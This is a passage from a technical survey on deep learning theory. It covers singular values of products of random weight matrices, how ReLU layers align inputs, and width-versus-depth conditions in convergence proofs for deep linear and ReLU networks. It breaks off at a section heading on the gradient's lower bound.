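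For large m, γ₁ is about −1/(2m) and γ₂ is about −1/m, so they differ by about 1/(2m). Losing one of m degrees of freedom lowers the logarithm of a squared length by about 1/m, and the exponent falls by half that because it is defined by the length itself. The ratio s₁/s₂ therefore grows like exp(L/(2m)). The large-width expansion in Hanin and Paouris omits the factor ½, so it gives twice this gap between the exponents.

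The formula also shows how the other singular values are distributed. Leaving out the small correction, exp(2γ_k) is (m − k + 1)/m, so the numbers s_k^(2/L) are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Hanin and Paouris prove that this uniform law holds approximately whenever L and m are both large, whatever their ratio. *Global Universality of Singular Values in Products of Many Large Random Matrices* (Hanin and Jiang, 2025) extends it to other weight distributions with mean 0, the right variance, a finite fourth moment and a bounded density. The density condition matters at extreme depths because, if a weight can take some value with positive probability, each layer has a small chance of having rank one, and a product of exponentially many layers is likely to contain such a layer.

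Under the uniform law, the median singular value at depth 100 is of the order of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁵. Whether the product keeps 100 inputs separate or merges them depends on its top few singular values. The ratio L/m affects those values but not the uniform law, so the law doesn't determine whether the inputs merge.

### Products longer than they are wide

Take L = 1,000 and m = 100. The approximate gap of 1/(2m) gives a ratio s₁/s₂ of e⁵, about 150, and the digamma formula gives about 160. At finite depth the exponents alone slightly understate the separation. Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026), in *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, derive the next correction in 1/L, which for the top two singular values amounts to a factor of about 2, so that a typical ratio is nearer 300. (The correction appears in print with the opposite sign. That cannot be right, since s₁ is never smaller than the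 stretch of a fixed vector.)

The ratio varies greatly from draw to draw. Each of the two logarithms has a standard deviation of about √(L/(2m)), or 2.2. If they are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the ratio by about 25. Hanin and Paouris prove that the top exponents are approximately independent and normal when L is well above m log² m. This example does not meet that condition, but they suspect that L much larger than m is enough. They also prove that, once L is much larger than m log m, s₁/s₂ is at least exp(cL/m) with high probability, for some constant c > 0.

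A product with such a gap is nearly a matrix of rank one. It maps every input x close to a multiple of one fixed vector, and only the multiple depends on x. In the example, the outputs for two perpendicular inputs are typically about 0.4 degrees apart, or nearly opposite if their multiples have different signs. The product also typically shrinks a fixed input to about 0.007 of its length, and even an input in the direction it shrinks least keeps only about an eighth. Rescaling the weights could correct the shrinkage but would not change the angle between outputs.

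A random product goes from having many significant directions to having one when its depth L is comparable to its width m. Akemann and colleagues explain this by comparing the random spread of each exponent with its distance from the next one. For the largest exponent of a complex Gaussian product, the spread is about √(m/L) times that distance. If L is much larger than m, the exponents are well separated and nearly deterministic. If L is much smaller than m, they overlap and repel one another, as the singular values of a single random matrix do.

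Liu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the largest singular value of complex Gaussian products. After suitable centring and scaling, its logarithm converges to a normal distribution if L/m goes to infinity. If L/m goes to zero while L grows, the limit is the Tracy–Widom distribution, which also describes the largest eigenvalue of a single large random matrix. If L/m approaches a positive constant, the limiting distribution depends on that constant. *Lyapunov exponents for products of truncated orthogonal matrices* (2025) reports an analogous transition for products of blocks cut out of unitary matrices, where the critical ratio also depends on block size.

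*Large Powers of Ginibre Matrices* (2026) studies products of one Gaussian matrix with itself, as in a simple recurrent network. The expected amplification of such a product departs from its infinite-width value once the number of factors reaches about √m, much earlier than for independent layers.

ReLU gates speed up the separation. Haas and colleagues calculate the exponents for Gaussian matrices with independent random gates, after excluding layers with too few open gates. With half the gates open, a layer has about m/2 active neurons, so the gap between the first two exponents is about 1/m, twice the linear value. In the example of 1,000 layers of width 100, the ratio s₁/s₂ then exceeds 20,000. This result describes the network's derivatives at one input and does not show how a ReLU network treats two inputs, which can open different gates.

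### Dynamical isometry

The strictest requirement is that every singular value of the network's input-output Jacobian be close to 1, a property Saxe and colleagues named dynamical isometry. Errors then travel back through the network with little distortion in any direction, whereas a correct average length only rules out distortion on average. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) cites their finding that deep linear networks have this property with orthogonal weights but not with Gaussian ones. The orthogonal case follows because a product of square orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so all its singular values are 1. Saxe and colleagues also found that the property holds to a good approximation in very deep nonlinear networks with random orthogonal weights of a suitable scale.

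Gaussian layers don't satisfy dynamical isometry at any width, because even one square Gaussian matrix has singular values spread from nearly 0 to 2. ReLU layers with ordinary random weights, including orthogonal ones, don't satisfy it either, because about half of the neurons are off for any given input and their directions are lost. But Du and Hu's theorem covers Gaussian networks, so gradient descent can converge without dynamical isometry. Their proof uses only near-isometry on the inputs and outputs, and the weaker √L bound for products of intermediate layers.

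### How ReLU layers align inputs

In a linear network the loss of angles is purely a finite-width effect, and two perpendicular inputs stay perpendicular at infinite width. ReLU layers bring inputs together even then. Their outputs have no negative coordinates, so two outputs are never more than 90 degrees apart, and the gates tend to leave smaller angles too. At infinite width an angle θ becomes θ′ after one layer, where

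cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

Opposite inputs come out at 90 degrees. An angle of 90 degrees shrinks to 71 after one layer and to 60 after two.

The angle shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller, because two nearly parallel inputs open almost the same gates and the layer acts on them almost linearly. For small angles, measured in radians, each layer reduces θ by about θ²/(3π). This increases 1/θ by about 1/(3π), so after L layers the angle is about 3π/L, which is roughly 5 degrees at depth 100 and half a degree at depth 1,000. The starting angle matters little unless it was already very small.

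Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, worked out the correction for finite width. For small angles and wide layers, the logarithm of sin²θ falls on average by

2θ/(3π) + 2/m

per layer, with a variance of about 8/m. The first term is the infinite-width effect. The second is twice the 1/m of a linear network, since two nearly parallel inputs share about m/2 open neurons. It does not fade as the angle closes, so the angle eventually shrinks exponentially, like exp(−L/m), instead of like 1/L. With θ near 3π/L the first term is about 2/L, and the two are therefore equal when the depth reaches the width.

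At width 100 and depth 100, the formula predicts that two inputs at a right angle end up about 3 degrees apart, compared with 5 degrees at infinite width. At depth 1,000, it predicts an angle of about four millionths of a radian, more than 2,000 times smaller than the infinite-width prediction, though the angle in an individual random network can be almost 100 times larger or smaller than this. Jakub and Nica tested their approximation on 5,000 random networks of width 256, with inputs that started 0.1 radians apart. After 30 layers, a statistical test could not distinguish the simulated angles from the predicted distribution.

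They also tested whether the angle at initialisation matters for training. They trained 45 architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and compared test accuracy with the predicted final angle between two perpendicular inputs. Architectures with smaller angles tended to be less accurate. Training lasted only one pass through the data, so the narrow, deep networks may have been slow to learn rather than unable to. The architectures also differed in depth and width, which could affect accuracy in other ways.

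## From near-isometry to convergence in deep linear networks

At initialization, a wide Gaussian network nearly preserves lengths on the span of its inputs and on its output space, and its middle products stretch no vector by more than a multiple of √L. Du and Hu used these properties to prove a guarantee that covers all of training. Earlier guarantees for deep linear networks, which they review, required special initializations. One applied when every layer started as the identity matrix, and it also required whitened inputs (uncorrelated and of equal variance) and a target matrix that was positive definite or close to the identity. Another required an initial loss below that of every low-rank solution, and a random initialization has an exponentially small probability of meeting this condition when the input and output dimensions are large.

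### The theorem

Let the columns of X be the n inputs and the columns of Y their targets. The rank of X is r, its largest singular value is ‖X‖, and its smallest non-zero singular value is σ. The condition number κ is ‖X‖²/σ², and d_out is the output dimension. Φ is the least-squares solution, the single matrix that best fits the targets. If several matrices fit equally well, Φ is the one with the smallest norm.

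Du and Hu draw every weight with variance 1 and multiply the network's output by 1/√(m^(L−1) d_out). This gives the same starting function as weights of variance 1/m in the hidden layers and 1/d_out in the last. The only difference is the scale of the learning rate, since a rate of η here has the same effect on a hidden layer as a rate of η/m on the smaller weights.

Their theorem requires a width of at least

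m ≥ C · L · max{ rκ³d_out(1 + ‖Φ‖²), rκ³ log(r/p), log L },

where C is a universal constant that they do not compute and p is the permitted probability of failure. The learning rate η may be at most d_out/(3L‖X‖²). Then, with probability at least 1 − p, every step multiplies the gap between the loss and its minimum by at most 1 − ηLσ²/(4d_out). At the largest permitted learning rate this factor is 1 − 1/(12κ).

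The number of samples n does not appear in the width bound. The gradients depend on the data only through XXᵀ and YXᵀ, so we can replace the n inputs with r inputs that have the same XXᵀ. For example, fifty thousand images that span a 20-dimensional space can be replaced with 20 inputs. The replacement also makes the minimum loss zero.

If κ = 1, the factor is 11/12, and reducing the loss by a factor of one million takes 159 steps. If κ = 10, it takes about 1,650. These numbers are the same at depth 10 and at depth 1,000, provided that each network meets its own width condition. The proof gives a slightly stronger result than the theorem states, because it bounds the length of the error vector by the same factor. The loss is the square of that length, so half as many steps are enough.

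### How one step changes the outputs

Let U be the matrix of the network's outputs on X. For each layer i, let Aᵢ be the product of the layers before it, applied to X, and let Bᵢ be the product of the layers after it. Divide each by √m for every weight matrix it contains, so that neither grows with depth merely because the weights have variance 1. The gradient for layer i is then proportional to Bᵢᵀ(U − Y)Aᵢᵀ. When all the layers take a step at once, the outputs change by

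U(t+1) − U(t) = −(η/d_out) · Σᵢ BᵢBᵢᵀ (U(t) − Y) AᵢᵀAᵢ + remainder,

where the remainder collects the terms in which two or more layers have changed.

The sum is a linear function of the error U − Y. If the entries of the error form one long vector e(t), some square matrix P(t) carries out this function, and

e(t+1) = (I − ηP(t)) e(t) + remainder.

P(t) is the Gram matrix of the gradients, with respect to all the weights, of each output coordinate at each training input. Each entry is the inner product of two of these gradients. The neural tangent kernel is the function that gives these inner products for any pair of inputs. If the eigenvalues of P(t) stay between two positive bounds, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate shrinks every component of the error at every step.

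Each layer contributes one term to P(t), a Kronecker product, whose eigenvalues are the eigenvalues of BᵢBᵢᵀ multiplied by those of AᵢᵀAᵢ. The smallest eigenvalue of P(t) is therefore at least

(1/d_out) · Σᵢ (smallest singular value of Bᵢ)² · (smallest singular value of Aᵢ)²,

and the same expression with the largest singular values bounds the largest eigenvalue from above. Suppose that every singular value of Bᵢ lies between 3/4 and 5/4, and every singular value of Aᵢ between 3σ/4 and 5‖X‖/4. Since (3/4)⁴ is about 0.32 and (5/4)⁴ about 2.4, all the eigenvalues of P(t) lie between 0.3Lσ²/d_out and 3L‖X‖²/d_out.

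The factor L appears in these bounds because all L layers move the outputs in a way that reduces the error, and their effects add up. The network behaves like ordinary linear regression with gradients L times as large, so its learning rate must be L times smaller. At the largest permitted rate, η times the largest eigenvalue is at most 1, and each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 0.1/κ. The remainder can cancel up to a sixth of this progress, which raises the bound to 1 − 1/(12κ).

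These constants are pessimistic. If the products preserved lengths exactly and κ were 1, the same learning rate would remove a third of the error at each step, and the loss would fall by a factor of a million in about 17 steps.

### The products at the start

The bounds on Aᵢ and Bᵢ at the first step use the lemma about one fixed vector. For q Gaussian layers, the lemma's bound fails with probability at most exp(−cm/q) for some constant c > 0.

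The proof starts from the fact that the squared length, divided by its mean, is a product of q independent factors χ²ₘ/m. For any λ > 0, applying Markov's inequality to the λ-th power of this product shows that the probability that the product exceeds eᶜ is at most e^(−λc) (E[(χ²ₘ/m)^λ])^q. The expectation is at most about exp(2λ²/m), so the probability is at most about exp(−λc + 2λ²q/m). Choosing λ = cm/(4q) minimizes this bound and gives exp(−c²m/(8q)). With c = log 1.1, the exponent is about −0.0011m/q. A negative λ gives the corresponding bound for vectors that become too short.

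At depth 100 and width 100,000, this bound is 0.3, while the log-normal law gives a probability of about 0.016 for the same event. The bound has the right dependence on m/q, but its constant is not sharp.

In the covering argument that follows, the inputs need a finer cover than the outputs, with a spacing of 0.01/√κ, because the error must be small even compared with the data's size in its smallest direction. This adds only a logarithm of κ to the required width. A network has about L²/2 products of consecutive middle layers, and the √L bound must hold for all of them at once. The total probability of failure is at most L² exp(−Ω(m/L)), and this bound is small only if m exceeds a multiple of L log L, which is why the theorem contains the term log L.

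### Why the bounds survive training

Gradient descent changes the weights at every step and makes them depend on the data, so the lemma does not apply after the first step. Du and Hu instead prove three statements together, by induction on the step t:

- The loss has fallen by at least the promised factor at every step so far.
- The products Aᵢ and Bᵢ have singular values within the bounds 3/4 and 5/4 given above, and the middle products stretch vectors by at most a multiple of √L.
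- No weight matrix has moved further than a fixed distance R from its starting value.

At the start, the covering argument gives the second statement with the tighter constants 0.8 and 1.2, and the other two hold trivially.

**From loss and products to movement.** The gradient for one layer is at most a constant times √(loss) · ‖X‖/√d_out, because the products on either side of the layer are near-isometries. The loss falls geometrically, so the lengths of all the steps add up to a finite total however long training lasts. If B is an upper bound on the starting loss, the total is at most

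R = 24 √(B d_out) ‖X‖ / (Lσ²).

R is proportional to 1/L because the learning rate is proportional to 1/L and the number of steps does not depend on L.

**From movement to products.** Write the weights of each layer as the starting matrix plus a change Δ, and multiply out the product Bᵢ. The leading term is the starting product. In the terms that follow it, one layer contributes its Δ instead of its starting matrix. There are at most L such terms. In each, the change has size at most R, which is R/√m after scaling. The product after the changed layer ends at the output and is a near-isometry, but the product before it lies in the middle of the network and may stretch vectors by a multiple of √L. Together these terms come to at most a constant times

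L · √L · R/√m = L^(3/2) R/√m.

The terms with s changed layers sum to at most the s-th power of this quantity. If m is a large enough multiple of L³R², the sum over all s is below 0.05, so the singular values stay between 0.8 − 0.05 and 1.2 + 0.05. For the products that start at the data, the total must be small compared with σ rather than ‖X‖, so the condition becomes m > C · L³R²κ.

The bounds on the singular values of the weight products give the bounds on the eigenvalues of P(t). The remainder is small enough if m exceeds a multiple of L d_out B‖X‖²/σ⁴, and the condition on movement already implies this bound on m. The loss therefore falls by the claimed factor at the next step, and the induction continues.

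### Where the depth enters the width

Depth enters the width condition through concentration and through the perturbation step. Concentration needs m well above L, because the failure probability is exp(−Ω(m/L)). The perturbation step needs m above L³R²κ. The starting loss is at most of order r‖X‖² for a target of moderate size, so R² is at most of order r d_out κ²/L², and

L³R²κ is at most of order L · r · d_out · κ³,

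which is the theorem's width. Of the three powers of L, two cancel against R² and one remains. The remaining power is the square of the √L by which a middle product can stretch a vector. If the middle products were near-isometries too, the condition would be m > C · L²R²κ, and the depth would cancel. An orthogonal start has this property, and with it Hu and colleagues removed depth from the width condition.

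The theorem describes how the width should scale, but it is not a guide to choosing a width. For example, if L = 100, r = 20, d_out = 10, κ = 1 and every unspecified constant in the proof is 1, then R is about 3.4 and L^(3/2)R is about 3,400. Keeping the perturbation below 0.05 then requires a width of several billion, and concentration alone requires about a million.

Du and Hu acknowledge that it is an open question whether the width must grow in proportion to rκ³d_out. Only the dependence on L is nearly settled, since much narrower Gaussian networks take exponentially long to train. Two related results suggest that κ³ is too high. With orthogonal initialization, Hu and colleagues need only κ². Their middle products stay near-isometric on the whole space, so they can bound the weights separately from the data and avoid the extra factor of κ. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear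 ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) also requires only κ² for linear networks with residual connections.

The perturbation step probably doesn't need the full rank r. The rank enters this step through the starting loss, which is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values of X. Dividing this sum by ‖X‖² gives the stable rank, which is at most r and much smaller when a few directions dominate the data. Near-isometry requires a width of order L times the larger of r and d_out, while the theorem requires L times their product. In the example, the factor multiplying L is 200 instead of 20. No one has shown that the product is necessary.

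### Momentum and weight decay

The same kind of induction works for other training algorithms. Nesterov's method adds a fraction of the previous movement to each step, which speeds up convergence on badly conditioned problems. In *A Convergence Analysis of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, Liu, Tao and Pan (2022) proved that, from a Gaussian start, the method shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − 1/(2√κ′) per step, where κ′ is about 5κ. For κ = 100, their bound guarantees a millionfold reduction in loss after about 600 steps, while Du and Hu's bound for gradient descent takes about 8,300. The width their proof requires is still linear in L, but it grows as the fifth power of κ′.

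Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, addresses an error on new data that the original theorem does not cover. Without it, training changes the first layer's weights only along directions in the span of the training inputs. An input direction outside that span therefore passes through a nearly unchanged random network and keeps roughly its initial random output. If new data has noise in such directions, the trained network adds a random error.

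*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Laus, Parkinson and colleagues, 2025) proves that weight decay removes this error when a network learns to recover signals in an unknown low-dimensional subspace from incomplete measurements. In the first phase, each step multiplies the training error by at most 1 − 1/(32κ), until the error reaches a level set by the strength of the weight decay. In a much longer second phase, the network's response to directions outside the data shrinks to an inverse power of the width, while the training error stays small. The number of steps is proportional to Lκ and to the logarithm of the width, and grows as the weight decay weakens. The required width is proportional to d_out and to the stable rank, and polynomial in L, though the paper does not claim it is linear in L. In experiments with five-layer networks of width 400, weight decay made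 the trained network considerably more robust to Gaussian noise.

### Training that stays near its start

R does not depend on the width, while the norm of a starting weight matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about m, so the relative change in the weights shrinks as the network gets wider. The induction also implies that the representation of the data in every hidden layer moves by at most 5 per cent of σ, on the scale of the starting network. The network fits the targets through many tiny coordinated changes, and its hidden layers still represent the data almost exactly as they did with the random starting weights.

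Wendin and Altafini call this regime by its common name, "lazy" learning, and describe its starting points as closer to a global minimum than to a saddle. In feature learning, by contrast, the hidden representations change substantially. Practical networks learn features, so a proof that excludes feature learning explains only part of why they train. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU gates, which can switch on or off as the weights move.

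Some results don't require the weights to stay close to their starting values, but most of them give no convergence rate. According to *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019), gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent for infinitely small steps, always converges to a critical point (where the gradient is zero) if XXᵀ has full rank. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends this to finite step sizes, with convergence to a global minimum from almost all starting weights. Neither result bounds the convergence time. Shamir's chains of single neurons also converge, but take exponentially many steps.

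Even convergence to critical points is harder to prove when each step uses a random subset of the data, as in practice. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves such convergence for a loss with an added penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty must grow at least as fast as the 2L-th power of the weights' norm, which excludes ordinary weight decay. Without a penalty the problem is open, because no one has shown that the weights stay bounded.

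*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves a rate for linear networks and many smooth activation functions, with any width, depth, starting weights and data. The smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is at most of order 1/T^(1/L). At depth 100, halving this bound takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many steps. A small gradient is also weak evidence of success in a deep narrow network, where the gradient is nearly zero before training begins. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) shows that gradient descent approaches a stationary point from almost all starting weights in a broad family of architectures that includes transformers. Mu and Klabjan point out that Wang's theorem needs a width greater than the number of samples times the dimension of the data.

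### Rates without staying near the start

Much sharper results are known for two-layer networks. The scale of the output determines how far the weights must move. When L = 2, Du and Hu divide the output by √(m d_out), so tiny changes to many neurons are enough to fit the data. Dividing by m instead makes the output an average over neurons, and each neuron's weights must then change by an amount that does not shrink as the width grows.

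Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, prove convergence at an explicit rate in this second scaling. In a network with one input and one output, let s be the average over neurons of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight. This is the slope of the function the network computes. If the target slope is β, gradient flow changes s at the rate

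ds/dt = −(p + q)(s − β),

where p and q are the averages of the squared incoming and outgoing weights. The sum p + q has the role of P(t). Training changes p, q and s, but conserves the difference p − q and the quantity pq − s². Starting from p = q = 1 and s = 0, this gives p = q = √(s² + 1), so p + q can never fall below its starting value of 2. If β is 10, p + q grows to about 20 by the end of training. The network learns ten times faster at the end than at the beginning, whereas in Du and Hu's proof P(t) stays within fixed bounds.

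The general theorem uses matrix versions of these conservation laws. If the starting weights are independent with variance v², the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−4v²μt), where t is time and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. For the squared loss, μ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. The required width is of order d_in + d_out, where d_in is the input dimension, and does not depend on κ or on the size of the target. Zhang and Peyré also prove convergence for finite step sizes. Related results for finite-width linear models include those in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021), where the rate depends partly on the imbalance between the two layers. *A Local Polyak-Lojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent* (2025) allows general losses, finite steps and general starting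 weights.

The conservation argument does not extend automatically to many layers. For deep linear residual networks, Zhang and Peyré must assume a bound on the products of the layers throughout training. Du and Hu prove such a bound by induction, but only by keeping the weights near their initial values.

In *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove convergence without requiring the weights to stay near their starting values. They fit a d × d target matrix with a product of four d × d matrices, starting from small Gaussian weights, and show that gradient descent converges globally in a number of steps polynomial in d. The target's singular values must all be equal, and the loss includes a penalty that keeps neighbouring layers balanced. They say that, outside Du and Hu's regime, no earlier result had proved global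 convergence from a random start for a linear network of more than two layers.

With complex weights the method succeeds with high probability, but with real weights the guarantee covers only about half of all initializations. In the other half, the initial product and the target have determinants of opposite sign, so a real product can reach the target only by passing through a singular matrix. Gradient flow from exactly balanced weights never passes through one. With complex weights, the determinant can reach its target value without passing through zero. Extra width also solves the problem, because the eigenvalues of P(t) depend on the partial products on either side of each layer, and in a wide network these can stay well conditioned while the full product passes through a singular matrix.

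## The convergence theorem of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song for ReLU networks

In a deep linear network, Du and Hu could control the products in the gradient throughout training because the weights hardly move. A ReLU network adds gates to these products, which determine whether each neuron passes its signal on or blocks it. If a neuron's weighted sum is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can switch its gate and make the gradient jump. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song proved that gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization still converges at a width polynomial in the depth. Most of their proof shows that few gates switch and that those few change the gradient only slightly.

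Multiplying the largest singular values of the layers gives a bound that grows exponentially with depth, not polynomially. The largest singular value of a single initial weight matrix is about 2.8, so the bound for 100 layers is about 10⁴⁵. In a very wide network, the actual product of 100 ReLU layers stretches no vector by more than about 23.

### The network and the data

The network starts with an untrained matrix A, which maps the input to m coordinates. Then come L trained matrices W₁, …, W_L of size m × m, and finally an untrained matrix B, which produces the d_out outputs:

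f(x) = B ReLU(W_L ⋯ ReLU(W₁ ReLU(Ax)) ⋯).

The entries of A and of the trained matrices have variance 2/m, and those of B have variance 1/d_out. L counts only the trained matrices, so the network has L + 2 weight layers. The two extra layers do not change any power of L.

Every training input has length 1, and its last coordinate is 1/√2, which acts as a bias. No two inputs are therefore more than 90 degrees apart. Any two inputs must also be at least δ apart. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, since no network can give two different outputs for the same input.

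The proof also requires δ to be at most c/L, for a small constant c. The theorem still covers inputs that are farther apart, because δ is only a lower bound on the distances between them. For example, if the inputs are all 0.5 apart, the theorem applies with δ = c/L. However, the upper limit on δ means that every factor of 1/δ in the required width contributes at least one factor of L.

The separation δ also usually depends on the number of samples n when the examples are drawn independently, as Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. In D dimensions, the closest two of n independent points are typically at a distance of order n^(−2/D), which is about 0.01 for 10,000 points in four dimensions. Their own theorem, proved concurrently by a similar method, is for two-class classification and requires separation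 only between inputs with different labels.

### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 covers gradient descent on the squared loss. It requires a width of

m ≥ d_out · poly(n, L, 1/δ),

where poly stands for some polynomial, and logarithmic factors are left out. With a learning rate proportional to 1/m, gradient descent then brings the loss below ε in a number of steps that is polynomial in n, L and 1/δ and proportional to log(1/ε). So the convergence is linear. The probability of success is at least 1 − exp(−Ω(log² m)), where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. The dimension of the input does not appear anywhere.

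Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, write out the theorem's polynomials, giving a width of d_out · n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ and n⁶L²/δ² · log(1/ε) steps. (Their own theorem lowers the powers of n and δ but keeps L¹², and they note that the concurrent theorem of Du and colleagues, for smooth activation functions, has a width exponential in L.) For 1,000 samples, ten layers, a separation of 0.1 and one output, n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ is 10⁹², which is far too wide to build. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song's theorem matters because it shows that the required width need not grow exponentially with depth for a standard random start and a standard algorithm.

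Theorem 2 covers stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of b training examples. The width condition is again polynomial, and according to Zou and Gu the number of steps grows like n⁷/(bδ²). When the batch is the whole training set (b = n), the power of n is 6, as in Theorem 1. A pass through the data takes n/b steps, so the bound on the number of passes grows like n⁶/δ² whatever the batch size.

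Allen-Zhu and colleagues extend the argument to other smooth loss functions, including non-convex ones, and to convolutional and residual networks.

### Lengths at the start

The proof begins with the untrained network. Lemma 7.1 concerns the hidden vectors h₀, h₁, …, h_L that an input produces on its way through the layers. For any ε up to 1, all of them, for all n inputs, have lengths between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, except with probability at most of order

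nL · exp(−Ω(mε²/L)).

The proof takes one input and writes Δ_ℓ for the ratio ‖h_ℓ‖²/‖h_{ℓ−1}‖². Given everything that happened in the earlier layers, W_ℓ is a fresh Gaussian matrix. The ratio Δ_ℓ is therefore distributed as (2/m)χ²_K, where K is the random number of open gates, whatever h_{ℓ−1} is. The logarithm of the squared length is a sum:

log‖h_ℓ‖² = log‖h₀‖² + log Δ₁ + … + log Δ_ℓ.

K lies between 0.4m and 0.6m except with probability exp(−Ω(m)). When K is in this range, each log Δ has a mean between −C/m and 0, for a constant C, and fluctuates about as much as a normal variable with variance of order 1/m. Subtracting the means leaves a martingale. The means add up to at most CL/m in absolute value, which is negligible once m is well above L/ε.

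Exponential moments and Markov's inequality bound the fluctuations, as in the linear case. For λ up to a small multiple of m, the average of exp(λ(log Δ − mean)), given the earlier layers, is at most exp(C′λ²/m) for another constant C′. Taking the layers one at a time, from last to first, multiplies these bounds. Markov's inequality with the best λ then shows that the sum exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−ε²m/(4C′L)). Adding the failure probabilities over n inputs and L layers gives the factor nL.

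A simpler proof would keep each layer's factor within 1 ± ε/L, so that the product of all L factors stays within about 1 ± ε. A single layer's factor falls outside its range with probability exp(−Ω(mε²/L²)), so the required width would grow like L² instead of L. The simpler proof allows for every layer's error having the same sign. With random layers the errors partly cancel, and the total error is about √L times a single layer's error instead of L times. At depth 100, the simpler proof would require about 100 times the width.

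The log-normal law, with a log-variance of 5L/m, gives the missing constant: the exponent is about 0.4mε²/L for small ε. For 50,000 inputs and 100 layers, with 99 per cent probability, the network must be about half a million units wide to keep every length within 10 per cent, and a little under 30,000 units wide to keep every length within 50 per cent.

### Products between layers

Lemma 7.3 bounds the products of consecutive layers, including their gates. The gates in these products depend on a hidden vector h, while the matrices act on another vector v. The sign-flip argument of Hanin and Nica still shows that the gates behave like coin flips, because reversing a neuron's weights w switches its gate without changing (w·v)², the amount the neuron adds to the squared length when its gate is open. The length of a fixed v therefore changes by random factors with the same distribution as those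 for h.

Dividing the coordinates into blocks, as Du and Hu do, then shows that no product of consecutive layers stretches any vector by more than a constant times √L. The failure probability is exp(−Ω(m/L)).

The proof also needs better bounds for sparse vectors, which have only s non-zero coordinates out of m. These vectors have far fewer directions to cover than general ones, so if s is below a small multiple of m/(L log m), the middle products stretch them by at most a constant factor. The product of all the later layers, including B, stretches a general vector by up to about √(m/d_out), but a sparse one by at most about √(s log m/d_out).

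### Keeping inputs apart

To fit different targets, the network must still be able to tell the inputs apart in its last hidden layer. Lemma 7.5 guarantees this. If δ ≤ c/L and

m ≥ C · L log(nL)/δ⁶,

then in every layer, for every pair of inputs, the part of one hidden vector perpendicular to the other has length at least δ/2. The failure probability is exp(−Ω(δ⁶m/L)).

The condition on δ fits the way ReLU layers align inputs at infinite width. If θ is the angle between two inputs, L layers increase 1/θ by about L/10. When θ starts at c/L for a small c, this increase is small compared with the initial 1/θ of L/c, so the angle hardly changes. Larger angles shrink to order 1/L anyway, so the assumption loses little more than a constant factor.

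The sixth power of δ appears because the proof needs inner products accurate to order δ³. The squared distance between two unit vectors at a small angle δ is about δ². Each layer lowers it by an amount of order δ³, and the random error must stay below that systematic decrease. Putting ε = δ³ in the exponent mε²/L gives mδ⁶/L.

This argument treats the errors in the inner products as unrelated to the distance. Two nearby inputs activate nearly the same ReLUs and pass through the same weights, so their errors are nearly equal and mostly cancel in the difference. In Jakub and Nica's approximation for finite width, the logarithm of sin²θ has a variance of only about 8/m per layer, whatever the angle. By that estimate, a width of order L log n is enough to keep all the pairs apart, and the factor 1/δ⁶ is an artifact of the proof.

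### How many gates can switch

Training moves the weights from W to W + W′, where the largest singular value of each layer's change is at most ω. Gradient descent computes W′ from the starting weights, so W′ cannot be treated as an independent random matrix. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead prove bounds that hold simultaneously for every W′ within this limit, including one that an adversary chose after seeing the starting weights.

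Allen-Zhu, Li and Song first bound the change in the weighted sums entering the gates of a given layer. Each of up to L earlier layers contributes a change of size ω, and the matrix product that carries it forward can stretch it by √L, so the main part of the total has length at most of order ωL^(3/2). In the linear proof, the same power of L multiplied the movement of the weights.

The number of switched gates follows from a trade-off. At the start, the m weighted sums in a layer are normal with a standard deviation of about 1/√m. For a small threshold ξ, a fraction of about ξ of them lie within ξ/√m of zero, and in the worst case all of these neurons switch. Switching any other neuron requires a change of at least ξ/√m in its own coordinate, which uses up ξ²/m of the squared length available. If the available length is s, at most ms²/ξ² such neurons can switch. The two counts, mξ and ms²/ξ²,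 are equal when ξ = s^(2/3), and with s = ωL^(3/2) both are

m · ω^(2/3) · L.

So a layer has at most this many switched gates, up to a constant factor. The argument requires ω to be below about L^(−9/2), ignoring logarithmic factors. At depth 100 this limit is 10⁻⁹, while the largest singular value of the starting matrix is about 2.8. With ω at the limit, at most about one gate in 10,000 switches.

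Switched gates affect the backward product, which carries the error from the output to a given layer. One can replace the old gates with the new ones a layer at a time and add up the changes. The difference between the old and new gates in one layer is non-zero only at the switched neurons, so the vector that comes out of it is sparse, and the remaining layers stretch it by at most √(log m/d_out) times the square root of the number of switched gates. The layers on the other side can contribute a factor of √L, and there are up to L layers to add up. Dividing by the normal size of the product, √(m/d_out), gives a relative change of order

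L · √L · √(ω^(2/3)L) = ω^(1/3)L²,

apart from a logarithm. Most of the depth dependence in the final theorem comes from this expression.

### The lower bound on the gradient

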